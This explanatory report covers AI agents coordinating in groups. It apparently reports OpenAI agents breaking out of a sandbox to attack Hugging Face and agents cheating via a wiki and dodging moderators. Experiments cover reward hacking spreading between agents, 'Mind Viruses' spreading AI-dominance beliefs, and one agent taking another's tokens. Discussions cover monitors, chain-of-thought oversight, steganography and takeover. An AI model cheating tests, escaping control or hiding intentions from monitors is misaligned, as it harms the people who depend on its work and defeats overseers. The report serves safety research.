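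But the wiki is relevant to OpenAI's explanation of the July attack. The technical report called the attack an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. On the wiki, agents with a different kind of task had already built their own board and used it to cheat. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) that such escapes may become normal as models improve. He fears that improvised channels will help agents form groups and develop their own goals.

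The wiki also differs from the July board in two ways. Answers one agent posted could help another pass, whereas the July agents put enormous effort into a check that did not exist. The wiki agents also reacted to people. When moderators began deleting pages in June, an agent posted directions to a backup page for the others. Anyone could read the wiki, and the moderators evidently noticed it, but they could not switch the agents off.

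### What OpenAI changed

Besides locking away IM1, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. By late August some research had resumed, but the largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI is moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes, with separate controls on the surrounding network, so that a single flaw should no longer let an agent out. It is also using its own models to search these defences for weaknesses.

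OpenAI now requires automatic monitors to read the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI began to release in September, and other models of its class, the rule covers all tool use. Before July, OpenAI had run such monitors on much of its other work, but not on the tests that led to the attack.

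The new rules for staff may matter as much as the software. OpenAI aims to notify researchers and security staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under such a rule, the responders who let the test continue on 27 June would have needed a reason to do so.

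In training, OpenAI is expanding its use of scoring programs that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building exercises, some to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and others to teach them to stay within their original task when they encounter exposed credentials or persuasive peers. Dropping teamwork training altogether would be simpler, but customers want agents that can divide large jobs among themselves.

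These measures address agents' willingness to treat a peer's "GO" as authorization more directly than their failure to alert humans. An agent can report that its own task is broken without reporting what other agents are doing, and OpenAI's published plan does not mention a channel for reporting other agents. Mowshowitz suggests that people could volunteer to receive warnings from AI systems and agree on a standard way for the systems to contact them. He expects some difficulty deciding which events agents should report and keeping false alarms from overwhelming the recipients.

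After the wiki became public, OpenAI also promised a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has limits and that the law should require companies to disclose. Others want more independent investigations. Krueger, who had warned about agent forums in March, said outside groups depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access. He wants dozens of investigators with no ties to the company to have as much time as they need.

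### Whether the changes will work

In an early test, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, and the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face.

A hundredfold reduction may still be too small when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. A proportional reduction would have left seven of the 700 attackers, and in July one agent, 38148c, was enough to start the attack. The estimate for the monitors is also generous, because OpenAI had since improved its monitoring methods specifically to recognise the behaviour seen in July. The next group of agents may do something the monitors have not been tuned to recognise.

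Mowshowitz welcomes most of the plan, particularly faster shutdowns and checks throughout training, but thinks OpenAI is treating symptoms. He argues that companies will keep putting impossible tasks into training by accident, so models must not be inclined to look for ways to cheat. He prefers Anthropic's approach, which relies more on shaping a model's character than on forbidding particular acts. He also calls for an investigation of an incident at Anthropic, so its approach evidently doesn't guarantee good behavior.

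The monitors depend on models writing down what they intend. OpenAI is relying more heavily on this evidence, but Nolan reports that in the company's own evaluations, Astra's chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

Monitoring could add to the problem. If training penalises a model for what a monitor reads, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by leaving its intentions out of the text. A commenter in a LessWrong thread by the user expertium sees a similar danger in closing one message board after another, because agents that still gain from communicating might eventually turn to *steganography*, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. The commenter accepts there are reasons not to worry much about this yet, and the July agents wrote their messages in more or less readable English.

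Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, is more alarmed. Cotra wrote in late August that, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. This is an impression, not a measurement on an agreed scale. Cotra also forecast, more definitely, that within about six months leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The July agents mostly tried to deceive an automatic scorer, and investigators had detailed transcripts of how they went about it. Agents trying to deceive people might leave much less evidence.

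## Experiments on how conventions and cheating spread between agents

Laboratory experiments can compare the same agents with and without one another's messages, a comparison that is missing for OpenAI's July board. Researchers decide what each agent sees and can change a single line of it. In such experiments, agents without a leader settle on shared conventions, and many copy a forbidden shortcut from a teammate. How readily they do so varies greatly with the model and the task.

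### The naming game

The *naming game* is a standard way to study how a group comes to share a word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play it in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), published in Science Advances in 2025. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points; otherwise both lose 50. The prompt shows an agent its last five games but never mentions a wider group, so the agent has a reason to match its current partner but none to seek agreement across the group.

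Four agents (A, B, C and D) and two letters (Q and M) are enough to see how it works. The percentages below are the choices that the researchers measured for one model, Llama 3.1 70B:

1. With no history, agents choose almost evenly, 49.2% Q and 50.8% M. Suppose A picks Q and B picks M, so both lose points, while C and D both pick M and gain.
2. After a failure, an agent usually switches to its partner's letter. After a success, it repeats its own. A now picks M 95.1% of the time and B picks Q 99.5% of the time, while C and D each stay with M 99.0% of the time. If A meets C, they match on M about 94% of the time. If B meets D, they almost always fail.
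3. A and C have now succeeded with M and are practically certain to pick it again. B has failed with both letters and returns to M 84.8% of the time. D switches to its last partner's letter, Q, 84.1% of the time. Three of the four now lean towards M.

B's choice in the third game shows where a group's preference can come from. B played M against Q, then Q against M, and went back to M 84.8% of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped goes back to Q only 45.1% of the time. The rules treat the letters identically, so this difference comes from the model. Over all the likely histories, agents choose M 56.3% of the time in their third game, and M's lead then grows because agents keep succeeding with it.

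In all 40 runs with 24 of these agents, the group settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a *collective bias*, and testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed it. Groups of Llama 3 70B agents also chose M in all 40 runs, and groups of Llama 2 agents did so in 36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs, which is weaker evidence of a bias because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

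When groups of 24 agents had ten letters to choose from, they agreed on one by about round 15 with three of the four models and took longer with Llama 2. Each agent played at least one game per round on average. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents agreed about as quickly as groups of 24.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, varied the size of the group, using four models and eleven pairs of words. To make large groups practical, the team recorded how each model chooses after every possible history, then drew choices from those records instead of querying the model each time. Groups sometimes reversed the preference their members had individually. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

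Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs with the smallest group shown and in every run with the largest. The group size at which chance stopped affecting the outcome ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A trial with ten agents therefore may not predict how thousands will behave.

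### How large a minority can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also started groups in complete agreement and added *committed* agents, which always played the other letter. They counted how many it took to win over the rest:

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 | 6 |
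| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 | 16 |

In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. In this experiment with agents, it ranged from 0% to 67%, which is a majority. It was 0% for Llama 3.1 agents because they gave up Q without any outside pressure. A small minority succeeded mainly when it promoted the letter the group would have chosen anyway.

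The agents' short memory also makes a convention easier to overturn. After meeting committed agents five times in a row, an agent has no record of any success with the old letter. For Llama 3, which had a shorter memory in this test, three meetings in a row are enough. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs per experiment.

### The agreement among 1,000 agents

*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, published in Science Advances, describes agents that came to agree on a meaningless choice without any reward. Several news stories covered the study in August 2026, including *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026). Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia released an earlier version in 2024 as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. De Marzo and Garcia also worked on the studies of Moltbook and the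 German wiki.

The agents begin evenly split between two arbitrary options. At each step a program picks one agent, shows it which option each of the others currently supports, and asks it to choose one. The agent has no memory and is not shown its own current choice. The prompt calls the others its "friends", which might encourage agreement, but the most advanced models behaved much the same under other wordings.

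The researchers describe the state of a group of *N* agents by *m*, the number supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by *N*. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is then approximately

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1].

The function tanh traces an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The number β, called the *majority force*, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of agents support the first option, so that *m* is 0.2. An agent with β = 0 ignores the majority and chooses the first option half the time. An agent with β = 1 chooses it about 60% of the time, which reproduces the existing split. With β = 3, the agent chooses it about 77% of the time, so the majority grows. The same equation describes how the atoms in a simple model of a magnet line up.

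A group needs a stronger majority force, β, to reach complete agreement than it needs for a majority to grow. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent disagrees with probability 1/(e^(2β) + 1). For β = 2 this is about 1.8%, or roughly one dissenter among 50 agents and 18 among 1,000. To keep the expected number of dissenters below about one, β has to exceed half the natural logarithm of *N*, the number of agents, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most of the models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew.

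The largest group that could reliably agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The team found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 1,000 agents, the largest size it tried. Weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo never agreed, even in groups of 50. In the 2024 version, the GPT-4 Turbo figure is based on a single simulation with 1,000 agents, and the Claude result is based on a measurement of its majority force.

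A press release on the study, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, concluded that existing models are better than people at reaching a shared solution. But no people took the test, and the comparison is with Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain about 150 to 200 relationships. Maintaining relationships is a different skill from reading a list and picking the more common letter. De Marzo was more careful, telling Öz only that "a basic ingredient is in place" for cooperation on complex tasks.

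Real choices are usually between options that mean something. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine mostly newer models on 100 pairs of opinions. They replaced *m* in the formula with *m* + *h*, where *h* is the model's own preference. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent chooses its preferred option about 60% of the time when the other agents are evenly split, but only 6% of the time when 90% of them support the alternative.

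A group can therefore get stuck on an opinion that its members would not choose if they started evenly split. This was possible for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. In one test, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them, and the group kept the opinion those agents had imposed. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

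De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck groups misaligned, meaning only that a group departs from its own usual choice, whether or not anybody would object. The pairs of options include harmless ones, such as cats and dogs. The newer models also complicate the earlier finding about group size. In a supplementary test with three of them, the majority force held steady or rose slightly as groups grew to 500.

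### Copying a teammate's cheat

Whether agents copy a harmless letter is weak evidence of whether they will copy something their owner has forbidden. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested the latter in 17 preregistered experiments, fixing each design and analysis in writing beforehand (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round. The agents ran on six commercial models, but about 80% of them used the same one, GPT-5.6 Luna.

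Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, if the task is to add up a list of numbers, a test might wrongly expect 8 for the list 3, 4. Correct code returns 7 and fails the test. An agent can cheat by adding a line that returns 8 for that list only. The instructions forbade this and told agents that could not complete the task to write ABORT and explain why.

Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents, which worked for three rounds. From the second round, agents could open a record of their teammates' submitted code, where code that had passed the visible tests was labeled "accepted". The cheating rate was 94% among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% among those whose record contained only honest work.

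This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of copying. Teammates worked on the same problem, and some problems lead to more cheating than others, so an agent with a cheat in its record may have been more likely to cheat anyway. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone that read the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team members that had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

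A later experiment is more convincing, because Vaid planted the record and varied only the number of accepted cheats in it. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 44% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, 96% when it contained one, and 100% when it contained three. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. A single example therefore made cheating more common, though the rise for Luna was much smaller than the gap between 4% and 94%.

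### What rejecting the cheat changed

Vaid tested whether rejection protects a team by showing agents the same cheat and changing only how it was labelled. In one experiment, groups of 84 agents saw it marked as accepted, marked as rejected or without a label, and most agents copied it even when it was marked as rejected. In another, with 168 agents per group, some agents saw it marked as accepted, while others also saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the culprit. The audit line lowered the share of agents who copied the cheat from 96% to 68%.

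Those labels came from the experimenter. In a further experiment, a second AI agent reviewed the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Another agent then saw each cheat with the reviewer's verdict, and cheated in 59 of the 172 cases (34%).

The 34% rate is far below the 96% that followed an accepted cheat but far above the 7% for agents working alone, so whether it counts as weak protection depends on the comparison. Vaid describes no matching group that saw an empty record under the same instructions, so it is unclear how many of the 59 would have cheated anyway. The agents also had a reason to doubt the verdict, because they could run the visible tests themselves and see that the rejected code passed.

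A rejected cheat also stays in the record as a working method, and on these problems it was the only code in the record that passed. Vaid considers this one of two explanations for the copying. The other is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Both have support. The sentence about acceptance led agents to cheat even without an example to copy, which fits the permission explanation. But when Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate, so most of the effect did not depend on a peer.

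Warnings worked better than rejection if they came early enough. When the cheat had no label, a chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning. The same kind of objection had no clear effect when it appeared as a note in the record. Vaid had a model write the warnings from a fixed prompt, so the experiments don't measure how often agents would give one.

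### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' previous code, without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents never did. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

On the problem where cheating spread, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Copying cannot explain most of that 11%, because at most six of the 191 agents free to choose in each network (about 3%) could have seen a cheat by then. In Vaid's follow-up, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. Seeing honest attempts fail can evidently lead agents to cheat without a bad example, which is a likely reason for the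 rest of the first-round cheating.

Every network contained a planted cheater, so there is no baseline for how far cheating would have risen without one. After the first round, the agents with cheating neighbours were also not a random selection. The planted records are therefore better evidence that copying causes cheating than the network results, which are only consistent with it.

The networks that worked on a different problem were an exception. All 3,055 agents in them followed the rule, even though each network also contained a planted cheater.

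### Other tests, and groups that resisted

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta found similar copying with a different method in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). They trained small models to fool the program that runs the tests, then showed the small models' code to 14 other models working on different problems. With ten examples of one type of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 77%. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 17%, GPT-5.5 in 0.4%, and most of the open models hardly ever did. With another type of cheat, no model cheated in more than 28% of its submissions.

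A model that rarely cheated on its first attempt could still cheat after failing. In one version of the test, GPT-5.5 went on to cheat in almost 30% of the cases where it failed and received the error messages.

In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The OpenAI models copied the cheats. The two studies used different model versions and different cheats, so neither supports a ranking of the companies. They do show that putting agents together does not inevitably lead to copying.

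Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat should spread. Suppose that each agent sees *k* passing solutions. Let θ be the chance that it cheats if exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* the chance that it passes when none is. While cheats are rare, their share of passing solutions is multiplied at each step by

*R* = *k*θ/*u*.

With *k* = 5 and θ = 10%, for example, an easy task with *u* = 80% gives *R* = 0.625, so the cheat dies out among honest solutions. A hard task with *u* = 25% gives *R* = 2, so the cheat's share doubles. In the Meta experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks cheating persisted in several models and grew in one chain of Gemini agents.

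Vaid's high rates are close to the worst case, because no honest solution could pass those tests and so every passing solution was a cheat. But the worst case does occur, since most of the tasks discussed on OpenAI's July board were ones that no model had ever solved.

Ideas can spread in the same way as methods, with similar exceptions. For *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme put six agents on a shared coding project and told one to win the others over to an idea by private message. The researchers had refined that agent's instructions over several generations to make the idea as catchy as possible. They counted an agent as converted if it clearly promoted the idea in its own memory file at the end.

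Enthusiasm for protecting whales spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which started a whale-sound project instead of doing their task. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Ideas spread poorly when they had to pass through an intermediary. A brief warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped nearly all conversions, though attackers could presumably refine their messages to get around it.

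### What the experiments can and cannot settle

Moltbook's public data are not enough to determine whether agents copy each other or act alike because of shared training. The wiki used by OpenAI's agents provides better evidence, but the agents that saw a given message may have differed in other ways from those that did not. Vaid avoided these problems by using a planted record and giving the same model the same problem and instructions, while varying how many cheats it could see. On average, only the cheats could account for the difference in results. Similar control in the naming game makes it possible to observe a convention forming without any owner asking for one.

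This certainty comes from leaving out most of an agent's normal surroundings. De Marzo's agents forget everything after each choice, and those in the naming game remember only five rounds. In Vaid's limited test of memory, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Little of the habit passed on through the notes, whereas false claims did persist in the memory files of OpenClaw agents. Agents may be more likely to write down a claim from a forum than a way to break a rule.

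Vaid's agents could use at most 20 tool calls, while the July agents had hours or days to encounter a cheat again, argue about it or be recruited. Longer tasks could make copying more common, but they also give honest agents more time to object. Vaid discusses a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to their group but had no means of stopping it.

Most of these groups ran on a single model, which makes agents more likely to agree and to make similar mistakes. The Meta study mixed models, and even small open models led stronger commercial ones to cheat. Nobody has yet run a large network that combines models that copy cheats with models that refuse to. In such a network, a few agents like Claude Opus 5.5 might contain a cheat by warning the others, or the others might ignore the warnings once the cheat had succeeded.

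The naming game also leaves out conflicting interests, because both players always win or lose together. A hobbyist's small trial, *The agents, they just want to talk* (snats, 2026), gave five GPT-5.6 agents a limited supply of tokens and told them to live as long as possible. In the first run, they left one another helpful notes in a shared folder. In the second, which used signed messages, they discovered that they could take each other's tokens, and one took 1,750 from another. Two runs without a comparison group prove little, but agents with different owners would often compete for something.

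None of the experiments includes an owner who can answer a question or withdraw permission. Vaid's agents could report the faulty test, but nobody could repair it so that code written without cheating would pass. An experiment could add an owner to half the teams. If cheating stopped spreading in those teams, owners would have a remedy that does not depend on how well a model resists its peers' influence.

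## Agent4Science and ClawInstitute: research forums for agents

The builders of research forums want agents' discussions to produce results that scientists can use. Agent4Science, from the University of Chicago, and ClawInstitute, from Harvard, both opened soon after Moltbook and took it as their model. Their agents post and review a great deal, but neither forum has published a discovery that outsiders have confirmed. Better evidence comes from a follow-up study by ClawInstitute's founders and from a third forum, EinsteinArena, where agents broke a geometry record with a result that a computer can check.

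### Agent4Science: personas, papers and takes

On Agent4Science, AI agents write both the papers and the reviews. Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist, directs the lab that built the site. He told Nature that the aim was to "imagine a different possibility of what knowledge production could look like", Claw Times reported. An earlier project from the lab, OpenAIReview, let people upload papers and get feedback from an AI reviewer.

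An owner first gives the agent a persona, starting with one of nine voices listed in the joining instructions, ClawHub's *Agent4Science*. These include academic, skeptical, contrarian and "meme-lord". A second setting determines what persuades the agent, so an "empiricist" puts data above theory and a "theorist" puts principles above data. A "spice level" from 0 to 10 controls how sharp its comments can be. The sample agent, Skeptical Sam, is set to 7 and demands to see *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes.

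The agent can then post a paper with an abstract and lists of claims, methods and limitations, and can link to its code. Other agents review the paper in posts called *takes*. A take has a stance, such as "hype" or "critical", a summary, a list of faults and a one-line verdict (the sample is "This is vibes, not science."). Agents debate each take in comments, where they can point to a passage in the paper and give a number for their confidence. They also vote on takes. The instructions tell agents to check the site every four hours or more.

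People can set up agents, direct them and read what they write, but they cannot post. The University of Chicago's Data Science Institute says human oversight is central to the platform. Owners control their own agents, but the joining instructions do not require a person to check a paper before other agents build on it.

Personas guarantee some disagreement, but it may not be useful, since an agent told to be contrarian may object to a sound paper as readily as to a bad one. Personas that run on the same model are also likely to make correlated errors, because a persona changes a model's tone more than its knowledge. The listed commands let an agent create and read papers but not revise them, so an agent that accepts a criticism would have to post a new paper.

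By April 2026, more than 150 agents had written roughly 40,000 comments, or about 270 each. The site allows each agent 50 comments a day, so 150 agents could write that many in less than six days. The total measures activity but not whether the papers improved.

Nobody has published a test of that. Tan's lab had already found that agents working alone can suggest promising research directions, so discussion would have to improve on what they do alone. A fair test could start with a hundred papers by agents. The agents would revise half of them after a discussion and the other half after the same amount of work alone, and experts would then judge all the papers without knowing which ones had been discussed.

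*AgentPanel* (2026) describes the closest thing to such a test, on a similar forum where people submit scientific questions and agents of different kinds discuss them. Between March and July, 467 agents took part in 1,508 threads. In the developers' experiments, the forum outperformed a debate among agents with a central organiser. When people compared it with AI tools they commonly used, 65% preferred it for the range of research directions and for early exploration. They were judging untested ideas, so their preference doesn't show whether the ideas were correct.

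Posting on Bluesky as chenhaotan, Tan called the dream of autonomous AI scientists "tempting" but argued that AI can speed up discovery only if scientists and AI interact in the right way. An accompanying essay calls autonomous AI scientists a mirage. Agent4Science therefore makes most sense as an experiment in how agents discuss research, with people still deciding which ideas deserve more work.

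### ClawInstitute's loop and its protein experiment

Marinka Zitnik's laboratory at Harvard Medical School and the Kempner Institute, a Harvard centre for research on intelligence, launched ClawInstitute in March. Zitnik Lab's launch note, *Claw Institute* (2026), describes it as a "research exchange for AI scientists". The project leads, Ada Fang and Shanghua Gao, started a group of OpenClaw agents and connected them to ToolUniverse, a library of more than 1,000 tools for analysing data and running computer experiments. The agents can therefore test one another's claims as well as argue about them.

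They work in a loop:

1. An agent reads new papers and proposes an idea.
2. It tests the idea with scientific tools, for example by searching a protein database or running a simulation.
3. Other agents review the result and object if they find a mistake.
4. The agent revises its idea and tests it again.

Gao says agents also adjust their own skills in response to criticism, so a lesson from one project should carry over to the next.

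John (2026), in *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate*, describes an early trial in which agents had to find mutations that would make a protein work better. Fang and her collaborators gave the agents measurements from other people's earlier experiments, in place of the results a laboratory would send back after making and testing each proposed version of the protein. They revealed these measurements in several rounds. In each round, the agents studied the earlier results with their tools and proposed further mutations. Over time they found ways to improve the protein's activity.

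John doesn't say how large the improvement was, and gives no baseline or comparison with a single agent. This matters because even a random search usually finds something better than it started with. Suppose the existing data cover 1,000 mutations and the agents try 20 in each of five rounds. Picking 100 mutations at random would give about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten best. The measurements may also have been in the underlying model's training data, if they had been public for long enough. The trial therefore shows that agents can carry out the loop, but provides no evidence that they gained from working together.

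### The case for constant exchange

Fang argues that science advances through conversation, citing Einstein's walks home with the logician Kurt Gödel. Most earlier AI scientists worked alone or with one or two reviewers. Agents could in principle exchange ideas more than people do, because they don't need sleep. Gao points out that a heartbeat keeps them working around the clock "without human supervision", and expects them to catch each other's mistakes.

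Unsupervised work is fairly harmless when the agents only look up old protein measurements, but riskier when they can act on other systems, as OpenAI's July agents could.

Fang told John that if agents are just left to converse, "we don't get anything useful." She thinks they lack "taste", a feeling for which questions are worth asking, so people still have to set the direction. She also worries that models are very similar and tend to agree with one another, and she compares them to a room full of like-minded people who never come up with a great idea. She calls getting agents to work together more productively "an unsolved task".

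Her worry weakens Gao's argument in particular, because extra hours of discussion will not correct a mistake if the agents are too alike to notice it or too agreeable to object.

### A team of agents against a single agent

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, May 2026) tested these ideas with a closed team of agents that shared a forum. The standard team had nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three analysed results and proposed experiments, and the other six ran the experiments. The agents criticised proposals on the forum before using any computing time on them, and kept a shared list of failed ideas. When progress stopped, they reopened the discussion and could form new groups around other ideas.

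The team also guarded against gains that were due to chance. If a change beat the current best result by more than twice the normal variation between runs, it became the new starting point for everyone. The agents repeated any experiment with a smaller gain and kept the change only if it helped both times.

One task again involved a protein, but here the agents had to improve a computer program that predicts the effects of mutations. The program ranked mutated versions of the coronavirus's spike protein by how strongly they bind to ACE2, the molecule on human cells that the virus attaches to. The score was *Spearman's correlation*, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the laboratory measurements exactly and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Both the team and a single agent started from Kermut, the best existing program:

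| Method | Average score | Gain over Kermut |
|---|---|---|
| Kermut | 0.747 | – |
| Single agent, three runs | 0.809 | 0.062 |
| AutoScientists team, three runs | 0.838 | 0.091 |

The single agent ran the same number of experiments and achieved about two thirds of the team's gain. The remaining gap of 0.029 is well above the variation between runs of about 0.005. But the team also used more tokens, so some of its advantage may come from thinking longer about each experiment.

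The improved program also worked beyond the data that the agents had developed it on. The researchers froze the best version and applied it to all 217 data sets in ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory measurements. Its average score was 0.700, compared with 0.657 for Kermut. It ranked mutations better but predicted the measured values slightly less accurately. Others can check this result, but it rests on existing data, and nobody made a new protein to test it.

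Gao and colleagues also ran ablations on four other tasks. In one version, agents could see one another's results but could not comment on them. In another, each agent worked entirely alone:

| Task | Full team | No comments | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a drug blocks a heart channel (higher is better) | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| How strongly drugs bind to blood proteins (higher is better) | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
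| How cells communicate (higher is better) | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

The full team did best every time, which is the clearest support so far for Fang's idea. But on both drug tasks, agents with no contact did better than agents that shared results without comments. Perhaps agents that see each other's results all take the same approach unless one of them objects. The difference may also be due to chance, since the table gives only one figure for each version and doesn't show how much results would vary between runs.

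More agents did not always help. In a harder version of the spike task, where agents had to build a program from scratch, ranking the teams by number of agents or posts would have reversed their order by score. A team of two scored 0.874, a team of four 0.835, a team of nine 0.670 and a team of fourteen 0.506. A single agent scored 0.593, which was better than the team of fourteen.

Results on the language-model task suggest that a team may help most after the easy improvements have run out. After 50 experiments, the team was ahead of a single agent by 0.0013, less than the 0.0015 that the researchers allow for chance. Both then continued from the team's best version. The team recorded seven improvements in 93 further experiments, although one was only a new measurement of the starting point, while the single agent found none in 100. The single agent mostly kept adjusting settings that were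 already close to their best values, and never proposed the change that gave the team its first gain.

### EinsteinArena and the kissing number

Agents on EinsteinArena have produced the strongest result from an open forum. The company Together AI and researchers at Stanford opened the site on 19 March 2026. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) names Moltbook as the starting point and asks whether agents on such a site can solve problems together that they can't solve alone. Each mathematical problem has a discussion board, a leaderboard with solutions that any agent can download, and a *verifier*, a public program that scores submissions.

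The best-known result concerns the *kissing number*, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is six in two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, and 12 in three dimensions. In eleven dimensions, where each point has eleven coordinates, nobody knows the exact number. For about 40 years the best known arrangement had 582 spheres. Mikhail Ganzhinov, a mathematician in Finland, raised the record to 592, and AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, raised it to 593 in 2025.

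The agents on EinsteinArena tried to place 594. If every sphere has radius 1, the centres of the outer spheres are all 2 away from the central one, and two outer spheres overlap if their centres *x* and *y* are less than 2 apart. The verifier adds up the shortfall for every pair:

*C* = Σ max(0, 2 − |*x* − *y*|).

An arrangement is valid only if *C* is exactly 0, but a falling score lets agents see that they are getting closer. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, traced what happened:

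1. Several agents improved one early arrangement but got stuck at a score of about 0.156.
2. On 8 April an agent called alpha_omega_agents submitted a very different arrangement that scored 0.0119. Some of its spheres still overlapped slightly.
3. Other agents took over this arrangement and shrank the overlaps. One of them, KawaiiCorgi, replaced the score with a smoother formula that was easier to minimise. The overlaps became too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the organisers had to rewrite the verifier to work with 80 digits.
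4. KawaiiCorgi noticed that many numbers describing the angles between spheres were almost whole. It rounded them off, and the overlaps disappeared completely.

The organisers then had agents extend the method, and the agents reached 604 spheres. They kept 496 spheres that all the arrangements from 594 to 600 had in common and added 108 in new positions. Anyone can check the result by computing the dot product *x*·*y* for each pair of spheres. Since |*x* − *y*|² = 8 − 2*x*·*y*, two spheres do not overlap as long as this product is at most 2.

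Together AI credits the forum with the whole jump from the old record of 593 to 604. Bianchi and colleagues report that agents on the forum reached 594 and that agents the organisers had put to work added the other ten. The later agents did rely on KawaiiCorgi's rounding method, so the forum contributed more than one sphere.

Mathematicians outside the project have accepted the record. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026), a study of dimension 12, credits AlphaEvolve and EinsteinArena with the progress in dimension 11. The earlier record was also easier to beat than its history suggests. In *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, an article from the Finnish computing institute HIIT, Ganzhinov had called the existing figure for dimension 11 "still quite weak" and predicted that it could go well beyond 600.

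### How much the forum contributed

KawaiiCorgi started from another agent's arrangement, so sharing clearly changed what it did. The discussion may have mattered less, because KawaiiCorgi could have downloaded the arrangement from the leaderboard without reading any posts. Nobody has run the same agents with the leaderboard but no discussion board, or given an equal number of agents the same computing power and kept them apart.

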